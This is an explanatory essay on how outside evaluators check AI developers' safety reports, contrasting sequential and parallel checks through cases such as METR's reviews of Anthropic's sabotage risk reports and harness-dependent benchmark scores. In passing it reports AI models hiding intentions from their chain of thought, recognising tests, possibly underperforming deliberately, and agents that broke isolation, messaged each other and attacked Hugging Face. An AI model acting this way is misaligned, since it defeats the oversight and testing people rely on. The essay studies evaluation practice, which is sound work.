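# Sequential and Parallel Checks on AI Developers' Safety Reports

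## What makes a second check sequential or parallel?

AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and outside organisations check the results they report. An outside check is sequential if it works from the developer's report or happens because of it. It is parallel if the outside organisation produces its own evidence without relying on the developer's results. The distinction matters because an organisation that relies on the developer's work can repeat its mistakes, but one that ignores it may do badly what the developer did well.

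A developer report is a company's own account, published or confidential, of its safety tests and its conclusions from them. Companies use names such as system card, model card or risk report, and they differ widely in how much they disclose about each test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes the usual process. An internal team tests whether the model crosses a threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own rules require extra protection. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests those too, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The report therefore contains both test results and a series of judgments about what they mean, and a reader can reasonably doubt any of those judgments.

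Few people dispute that developers should test their own models, since they know the systems best and have all the relevant material. But they may go easy on themselves, as NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government policy paper, points out. It also notes that self-assessment will often be the starting point for an independent one. Publishing more would only partly address the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the missing detail is also legitimately secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for bringing in outsiders, who can see what the public cannot and then publish reasoned conclusions.

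The idea predates the current generation of models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The possible forms it sketched ranged from internal audits with published results to a body with government-backed power to punish. It already covered both arrangements, since an audit could confirm or refute a developer's earlier claims or measure the developer against an independent standard.

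The third-party evaluators of 2026 are few and varied. METR is a nonprofit that measures, among other things, how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture recently became an evaluator too. Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which argues that part of an outside evaluator's legitimacy comes from choosing which risks to test for.

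*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of this outside work has consisted of sending tests to a saved version of the model over a remote connection. That began to change in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

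### One claim, two checks

A hypothetical developer reports 40 evaluations of a new model and concludes that the model is below the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability. In the evaluations, the model attempts tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or taking control of a practice server.

An evaluator making a sequential check asks for the transcripts of the 40 evaluations, the scoring rules, and the reasoning that leads from the scores to the conclusion. It might discover that the scoring software marked a successful break-in as a failure, or that none of the 40 tasks requires the model to combine several steps. The evaluator can then say whether the reported evidence supports the claim.

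An evaluator making a parallel check asks for access to the model. It writes its own break-in tasks and builds its own harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. It also does its own elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to bring out what the model can do. It then reaches its own view on whether the model is below the threshold, without relying on the 40 results.

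Both evaluators took the claim they were checking from the developer. This does not make a check sequential, because the claim defines what to check without providing evidence that it is true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, which could be done with the developer's evidence or the evaluator's own.

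### Evidence, trigger and information

"Relying on the developer" is still too vague, because a second check can depend on the first in at least three ways, and an arrangement can have one without the others.

One kind of dependence is for evidence, where the evaluator examines data that the developer produced. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the nonpublic evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR also had its own earlier measurements of several Claude models, though it had not collected them for the review. For its later review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is far more than an ordinary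 reader gets, but nearly all of it came from the developer.

A check is also sequential if it takes place only when the developer's own tests flag something, even if the evaluator writes every test itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which says the company will work with third parties "when available and feasible" if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, for example because of its internal Capabilities Report. The study gave OpenAI 25% on whether third parties replicate its evaluations. Suppose the invented developer's 40 evaluations overlook a real danger. The developer then sees no reason for deeper testing and never calls the evaluator, however good the evaluator's tests would have been.

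Finally, a check has dependence for information if the evaluator knows the developer's result before reaching its own. A check without this dependence is blind: the evaluator records its finding before learning the developer's. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, makes the same distinction. Under "serial dependency", the reviewer starts from the first analysis, whereas "independent analysis" withholds it until the reviewer has finished, so the reviewer never has to try to disregard a result they have already seen. How much that knowledge distorts a second judgment is an empirical question, and the definitions don't depend on the answer. If an evaluator reads all 40 results, sets them aside, and runs tests that don't use them as evidence, the check is parallel but not blind.

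Here are some second checks that the invented developer's claim might receive:

| What the evaluator does | Developer's evidence? | Triggered by developer's result? | Knows developer's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report and examines the 40 transcripts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores the 40 transcripts with the developer's scores hidden | Yes | No | No |
| Writes its own tests, but only because one of the 40 came close to the threshold | No | Yes | Usually |
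| Reads the report, then writes and runs its own tests | No | No | Yes |
| Runs its own tests and records a finding before seeing the report | No | No | No |

The table includes the word "usually" because an evaluator who knows that the developer requests outside tests only when something looks worrying learns part of the first check's result from the request. The developer could prevent this by also commissioning outside tests at random.

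The table leaves out dates because a check's timing does not determine whether it is sequential or parallel. An evaluator who tests the model six months after release, without ever having used the developer's results, has made a parallel check. A sequential check can also come very early. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a review of test methods is most valuable while the developer can still refine the designs, which may be before it has any results. Such a review is still sequential because the reviewer is studying only the developer's tests.

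Timing is a particularly poor guide when evaluators work inside the company. They may work in the same weeks as the developer's own testers, and so appear to run in parallel, but their check is sequential if all their evidence comes from the developer's logs. Timing can also make a parallel check look sequential. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that earlier outside tests often took place on the final version of a model shortly before its release. The developer would normally have had its own results by then, but the outside tests were still parallel if the evaluator designed and ran them without using those results.

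An evaluator's access is a separate matter from whether its check is sequential or parallel. Both kinds of evaluator need the developer's permission to examine anything unreleased, and that permission comes with conditions. Under the November agreements, OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the outside teams and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to more employees. These limits can weaken either kind of check, and an evaluator with generous access may still only read the developer's files.

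### Turning two findings into one decision

If the parallel evaluator finds that the invented developer's model is above the threshold, its finding conflicts with the developer's. Whether the company releases the model then depends on the combination rule, which turns the two findings into one decision. The rule might block release if either party warns, or only if both do. It might also let the company's managers read both findings and decide as they see fit, but an outsider can't verify a rule like that.

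The same two findings can thus lead to release or delay, and whether the checks are sequential or parallel does not generally determine which. The exception is a sequential arrangement in which the developer calls the evaluator only after its own tests raise an alarm, and the evaluator can cancel that alarm. The company has then in effect adopted the rule that both must warn before a release is delayed, and it may not have noticed doing so.

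Current proposals give more detail on who should hear a finding than on what must happen next. Charnock and colleagues list four options for escalation: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, the board or a similar body, or a government. They recommend naming an accountable employee and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board. This is sensible, but a board that has heard the warning can still release the model. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

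### Other names for these arrangements

People in the field rarely speak of sequential and parallel checks. They speak of audits, red teaming, evaluations and assessments, and a speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* complains that they sometimes use these words as synonyms and sometimes for dramatically different activities. Three more careful vocabularies are worth translating into sequential and parallel terms, partly because none of them fits exactly.

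The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments by function. Confirmation examines how the developer performed its assessments and whether the conclusions follow. It includes replication, methodology review and holistic review of the safety argument. All of these are sequential, even replication, which produces new data but reruns the developer's tests. In robustness assessments, the outside party applies its own methods, so the evidence is parallel, though the assessments are rarely blind. The Forum suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities so they don't waste effort rediscovering them. It also suggests that confirmation may suffice for models far from a threshold, with robustness work added for those close to one. If the developer's own tests decide how far away a model is, they also determine whether the parallel check takes place.

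Supplementation, the Forum's remaining function, improves the first check rather than adding a second. If the hypothetical developer hires a security firm to write ten of its 40 evaluations, somebody else still has to do the second check.

OpenAI's four agreements mix these functions. Transluce's task is confirmation, because it will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Goodfire will help to debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks much more like supplementation. Apollo Research's task is a hybrid, because it will receive training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour, but also the tools to run its own tests, according to terms the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not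 attempted subversion during internal use. New tests can't establish what models did in the past, so Apollo will have to rely largely on OpenAI's records for that claim.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates fact generation, such as running a dangerous-capability test, from evidence analysis, which means weighing such facts, most of them supplied by the company, to judge the overall risk. He thinks the two take quite different skills and finds it weird that people conflate them so often. He also suspects that, in the period of greatest risk, third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts. If he is right, much outside scrutiny will stay sequential however independent the evaluators are.

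Shlegeris's examples mostly fit the definitions above. He classifies the capability tests by METR and AISI as fact generation and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as evidence analysis. His distinction does not match the definitions for triggered tests or for a rerun of the developer's tests, which generates facts but remains sequential. The mismatch arises because his distinction concerns the kind of work the evaluator does, which does not fully determine what that work depends on.

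Accountants have the oldest version of the distinction. The accountancy body ACCA explains that the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial statements classes every engagement as either an attestation engagement or a direct engagement. *Basis for Conclusions* (2013), a staff paper from the IAASB, the board that sets the standard, distinguishes the two by who measures the subject against the criteria. In an attestation engagement, someone else, typically the company, does the measuring and the accountant examines the result, while in a direct engagement the accountant does the measuring. Attestation corresponds closely to a sequential check. A direct engagement corresponds to a parallel check only if the company has also measured the subject; otherwise it is the first check, done by an outsider.

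Some who commented on the IAASB's draft standard asked whether an accountant can be independent at all in a direct engagement, since the accountant prepares the information and may help choose the criteria. The IAASB eventually wrote the standard for attestation alone and left practitioners to adapt it for direct work, mainly because a text covering both had become too hard to follow. The same question applies to AI, although people who write about AI tend to assume that an evaluator grows more independent as it does more of its own testing. An evaluator that writes its own cyber tests, builds its own harness and decides which score counts as dangerous has also produced a report that nobody else has checked.

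## What does a check of the developer's own report catch and miss?

An evaluator who works from the developer's report can rerun the reported tests, judge whether the tests were good, or examine the argument from the results to the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum calls these replication, methodology review and holistic review. Each needs different access and finds different mistakes. None of them deals well with evidence the developer didn't share with the evaluator.

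### Replication

To replicate the hypothetical developer's 40 cyber evaluations, an evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full description of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. It then reruns the tests and compares the scores. It can rerun all 40 if it has enough time and money, but according to the Forum, evaluators more often pick the results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold.

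Replication mainly catches errors in how the developer ran its tests. The scoring software may have a bug, or the model may do much better when the evaluator rewords a prompt slightly. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can also change a score without anyone noticing.

A rerun can give a different score even if nobody made a mistake, because models do not answer the same way every time. Suppose the model solved 12 of the 40 tasks and the developer's threshold is 15. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task, its score will average 12, but it will reach 15 or more in about one run out of five. An evaluator who reruns the tests once and gets 15 has therefore learned little. Averaging ten runs would reduce the typical error due to chance from about three tasks to about one, but would require ten times as much testing.

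The more serious limit is that rerunning a badly designed test doesn't fix its design. If none of the 40 tasks resembles a real attack, the evaluator can reproduce the developer's score perfectly and both will be wrong about the danger. Rerunning the test can also be difficult in practice, because a developer may have used infrastructure or trade secrets that it can't safely share.

### Methodology review

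In a methodology review, the evaluator reads the test designs, scoring rules and statistical methods without rerunning anything. The evaluator asks whether a high score requires the dangerous ability, whether the tests leave out important kinds of task or user, and whether the scoring supports the conclusion. The evaluator might object that the 40 cyber tasks reward solving puzzles rather than attacking real systems, or that they are so hard that a model could fail them all and still be dangerous.

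METR did a review of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous it could become if someone did so to cause harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. The biology training used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser, while the cybersecurity training used practice hacking challenges.

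OpenAI consulted METR and other outside reviewers while it could still change the experiments. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried the method. METR then met the researchers to ask questions, made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

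Several of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already outscored experts on the company's three other biology tests, so ProtocolQA could plausibly decide whether a model counted as having "High" capability, one of the thresholds in OpenAI's safety rules. METR asked for more checks on the test's reliability. Because an earlier version had overestimated performance, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. It also added training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, made up of protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. Correcting the test should lower the scores and better training should raise them, so METR was not simply pushing for a more alarming result.

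OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations in its model card, while METR's table adds up to eight. The more important disagreement is about the one urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed, a request for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it makes this judgment holistically, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasons for them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach High. METR could help improve the measurement, but it couldn't check whether the result reached High.

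OpenAI also set a narrow scope. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, and the company had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. OpenAI did not ask it what would happen if a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and released the result for others to build on. These limits seem reasonable to me for a quick review, but the review would not have covered a danger outside them.

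The transcripts METR saw came from o4-mini, so they could not reveal a mistake in the later experiments on gpt-oss. METR read the published paper afterwards, but a paper seldom contains enough detail to expose a software fault. The Forum acknowledges that methodology review in general cannot catch errors that only appear when somebody runs the tests.

### Holistic review

A holistic review examines the whole argument for a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully help with a cyberattack". The evaluator identifies the claims the argument needs, the evidence for each, and any unstated assumptions. To do this, the evaluator needs the developer's risk analysis and decision criteria as well as its test results. According to the Forum, reviewers often find that developers treat the failure to find a danger as proof that there is none, select favourable data, or underestimate what attackers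 can do.

Anthropic has repeatedly asked METR for such reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in a series, considered whether the company's models might act against its wishes in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

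METR had almost ten weeks for its review, from August 20 to October 26, 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and argued that a model with bad intentions would have to plan and that the plan would show there. METR replied that the model might act on such intentions by something like instinct, without writing them down, especially if training had discouraged it from expressing them.

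METR also questioned some earlier exercises in which auditors had found flaws that researchers planted in a model. The flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them gave little assurance that auditors would find rare or subtle ones. METR could make this objection without running any tests, because it was about what the existing results implied. Rerunning the exercises would have shown only that the auditors could find the same flaws again.

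Both the report and the review went through several revisions. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three and nine. Some of the issues in the final version are new, so Anthropic resolved more issues than the difference between the totals. These fixes are a benefit of working with the developer, but a reader who sees only the revised argument can't easily tell how weak it was at first.

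METR dealt with that problem in its review of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated February 11 and March 3, and recommended that readers use the first, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it thought evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, might have weakened Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

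METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. I think this is reasonable evidence, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model. A review that reaches the right conclusion after release may have had to rely on evidence that a review before release would lack.

Sometimes METR has rejected the argument itself. The section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that models might automate AI research relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published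 the updated review alongside the original, and the update took account of the changes that Anthropic planned to make.

Rejecting the argument did not establish that the models were dangerous. A holistic review can show that a conclusion lacks support, but if the evidence is poor, someone has to collect better evidence to find out whether the conclusion is false.

Reviewers can do some of this with public material alone. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0, a framework for assessing structured safety arguments, to examine Google DeepMind's published argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme. They found new concerns about the argument's scope, which they say materially affect how far decision-makers can use it. However, outsiders working only from public material cannot know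 what else the developer had in its files.

### Omitted evidence

Suppose someone at the hypothetical developer tried the model with a better harness, and it solved 20 of the 40 cyber tasks instead of 12. They considered this product research and never told the safety team. The 40 results in the developer's report are scored correctly, and an evaluator can replicate them. The tests are sensible and the conclusion follows from them. A methodology reviewer might ask whether anyone had tried a better harness, but the safety team would honestly answer that it knew of no such attempt.

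The main weakness of a sequential check is that an evaluator can find mistakes in the evidence it has but often can't tell when evidence is missing. Deliberate concealment would make this worse, but the example shows that the problem can occur without it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a few missing details can matter. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentator's blog post (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible, and an evaluator who had read only the public version would probably have found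 nothing in it to correct.

METR had the private version and extensive internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" how much research was speeding up. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

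Such access varies a lot from one review to the next, even between sections of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR thus had less information for its latest review of Anthropic's case on sabotage and misalignment than for its first, when it also questioned the company at length. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the latest review but did neither.

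### Asking for what is missing

An evaluator can ask the developer about omissions, which it can't find just by reading the report more carefully. For the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked whether each was true. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. A catch-all assumption was that Anthropic's researchers had shared with METR everything else they knew that was essential for estimating the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities.

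Such a list is useful because a company must either disclose an awkward fact or make a false statement, where before it could have said nothing. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and arranged to interview employees who had not yet read them. By the time of the review, it had interviewed only one. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring, but one employee can't know everything that happens at a company.

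The checklist did lead Anthropic to correct an important claim about chain of thought. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it is going to do. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR's objection that the model might not write down bad intentions rests partly on this correction.

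Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to mislead METR. It apparently did not know the answer well enough until an outsider pressed it. Asking more generally whether the report was complete might never have prompted anyone to look.

### Facts that only the developer has

The same episode supports the best reply to the worry about omitted evidence, which is that an evaluator often needs the developer's records. METR could not have learned how Anthropic had trained the model from ordinary tests of the finished version. METR also asked about the increase in computing power between models, a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions, and whether any employee had raised an alarm internally. An outsider who ignored everything the developer said would have learned little or nothing about these matters.

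A check that relies on the developer's records depends on their accuracy. Anthropic gave METR its estimates of how much effective computing power had grown and some of the method behind them. METR could not verify the figures directly, so it could only judge whether they were plausible and whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from them.

In another example, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let automated graders see its models' chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning during some of its training, which it tries to avoid. Its published analysis found no clear loss in the company's ability to monitor the models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis after discussions with OpenAI staff.

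If the training had taught the models to keep suspicious thoughts out of their reasoning, an outside tester would have seen clean transcripts too. The tester would have needed to know about the training to see why the transcripts might not be trustworthy. But Redwood Research could assess the problem only because OpenAI had noticed it and decided to publish it. If OpenAI had missed similar mistakes affecting other models, a review of its analysis would not have revealed them.

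METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows the same dependence when outsiders do their own analysis. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR studied the agents' records and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR went beyond checking OpenAI's own report and produced these findings itself, but it relied on records that OpenAI had supplied.

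METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the data it received had limitations, and OpenAI invited it back twice to review more data and run additional experiments. METR also needed AI to analyse the transcripts, and one commenter objected that it had used the same model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If that model had hidden the agents' bad behaviour, METR might have received a misleading summary even if the records were complete.

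The return visits count in OpenAI's favour. They also show why omissions are easier to deal with after an incident than before a release. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in, and disclosed it publicly before OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have left out the whole event. Before a release, there is usually no victim to point out a dangerous ability that the developer has overlooked.

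### Who gets to see the evidence

Letting evaluators look for evidence themselves addresses the problem more directly than giving them a better-prepared file. METR's team at Anthropic has been able to do this since October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, but Anthropic can redact some information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. An evaluator with this access might find the better harness that the hypothetical safety team never heard about.

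People outside the company may still be unable to see the evidence behind a reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a separate project from the new arrangement. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's redactions to the 2025 sabotage report had been relatively small, and METR had judged them justified. In the 2026 assessment, METR could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, but not what the material was.

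Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors speed up too, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but the drawback is also considerable, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

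Buck Shlegeris calls this approach "evidence-laundering", meaning that it turns private facts into a conclusion an evaluator can share. He doesn't intend the term as an insult. He contrasts METR's first sabotage review with Redwood's review of OpenAI and the external review of DeepMind's safety case, in which readers can see the facts behind the conclusions. A reviewer who uses only public facts gives readers more to check but may miss what matters most.

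He also asks how to judge a company that withholds information. If evaluators make their best guess, a company with surprisingly bad results gains by keeping quiet. But if they assume the worst, they may badly misjudge a company that is merely private, and its employees will notice. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies, initially gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

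Better access would reduce this problem because the evaluator would have to guess less, but it doesn't help when the evidence doesn't exist. If nobody at the hypothetical developer ever tried the better harness, six outsiders with the same access as employees could search its files for months without finding the result, because someone would first have to build the harness and run the test.

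## What does an independent test run alongside the developer's catch and miss?

An outside evaluator that runs its own tests can build the harness that the hypothetical developer's safety team never heard about, so a parallel check can find dangers that nobody at the company looked for. But the evaluator has to repeat much of the developer's work, usually with less time and less experience of the model, so it may miss abilities that take a lot of effort to bring out.

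### From the question to the score

The evaluator first decides what to measure. The hypothetical developer claims that its model is below a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, and the evaluator can adopt the developer's definition of that threshold or write its own. Adopting it makes the results easier to compare, but if the definition leaves out something dangerous, both parties will overlook it. An evaluator with its own definition might notice the gap, but the two may then argue about what "dangerous" means. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the field lacks technical standards for these evaluations, so results can be hard to compare even when everyone works carefully.

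Next the evaluator needs access to the model. If the company's safeguards are on, the model may refuse a break-in task that it could easily do, so the test would measure the safeguards as well as the model's ability. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before GPT-6 Astra, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one, and could read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding harness. Using such a guide doesn't make a check sequential, because the guide isn't evidence of what the model can do.

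An outside evaluator is most likely to fall short at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. If the model takes control of a practice server without cheating, it evidently has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools, a bad prompt or too little computing power. A high score from an outside evaluator is therefore stronger evidence that the model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. AISI reports that standard evaluations cap how much computing an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

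The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success, and this decision changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20. The evaluator compares its result with the developer's only after scoring.

### Reading a disagreement

Suppose the evaluator writes 30 break-in tasks and the model solves 15 (50%), while the developer had reported 12 out of 40 (30%). The developer may have made a mistake, but the evaluator may also have used a different version of the model, a better harness, easier tasks or a more generous scoring rule, or put more work into the prompts. Even if the two sets of tasks were equally hard and nothing else differed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

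The best way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time. Here the two parties agree on the model version and scoring rule, then try each set of tasks in each harness:

| | Developer's 40 tasks | Evaluator's 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's harness | 12 solved (30%) | 9 solved (30%) |
| Evaluator's harness | 20 solved (50%) | 15 solved (50%) |

In this invented case, the gap comes from the harness, and the better harness raises the model's score above the developer's threshold of 15. If the model had instead solved 30% of the developer's tasks and 50% of the evaluator's in both harnesses, the gap would come from the tasks, and the developer and evaluator would have to argue about which set is more like a real attack. If they ran the same tasks on the same version of the model in the same way and still got very different scores, one of them probably made an error.

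This comparison is partly a sequential check, because the developer has to share its tasks and harness. The evaluator's original result of 15 out of 30 is still a parallel one.

Published disagreements rarely have such a clear explanation. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the next-best model scored about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, suggests that the test setup or the version of o3 may have differed. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said at the announcement that the company used "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more computing per problem. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores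 lower*, OpenAI's figure probably came from a version of o3 that used more computing than the released one.

Both scores may therefore have been right. A customer deciding whether to pay for o3 needed something like Epoch's figure, while someone worried about what a rich and determined user could do with the model needed OpenAI's. FrontierMath doesn't test for danger, but if it did, Epoch's result would have been more reassuring than OpenAI's.

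Epoch was also not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch kept a separate set private so that it could still test independently. Without that private set, a matching score would have been weak confirmation, because outsiders would have had to trust that OpenAI hadn't trained on the answers.

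### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's own report, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives a score of 99.9%.

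OpenAI had found the likely reason for the gap while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so Sol had to keep working out the same game. When OpenAI turned on the two settings that it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

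In this case the developer found a weakness in the outside test, so comparing results can help correct the evaluator's work as well as the developer's. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. It keeps the Standard harness because it wants to test all companies' models under the same conditions, which makes sense for ranking them. For a safety decision, the Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant, because an attacker would presumably use whatever features make the model work best.

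The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. In the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three higher settings. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Astra was approaching the limit of what it could do in the Standard harness, but an evaluator who saw only the Standard scores might reasonably have thought that the model was approaching its own limit.

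OpenAI's launch page lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning this. Sol's 38.3% isn't a perfect substitute for the 7.8% because it covers only the public games. With the official harness, Sol scored higher on those games than on the benchmark overall, so the choice of games apparently affects the score too. Still, Astra's improvement over Sol was almost certainly smaller than the launch page suggests.

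### When the model cheats

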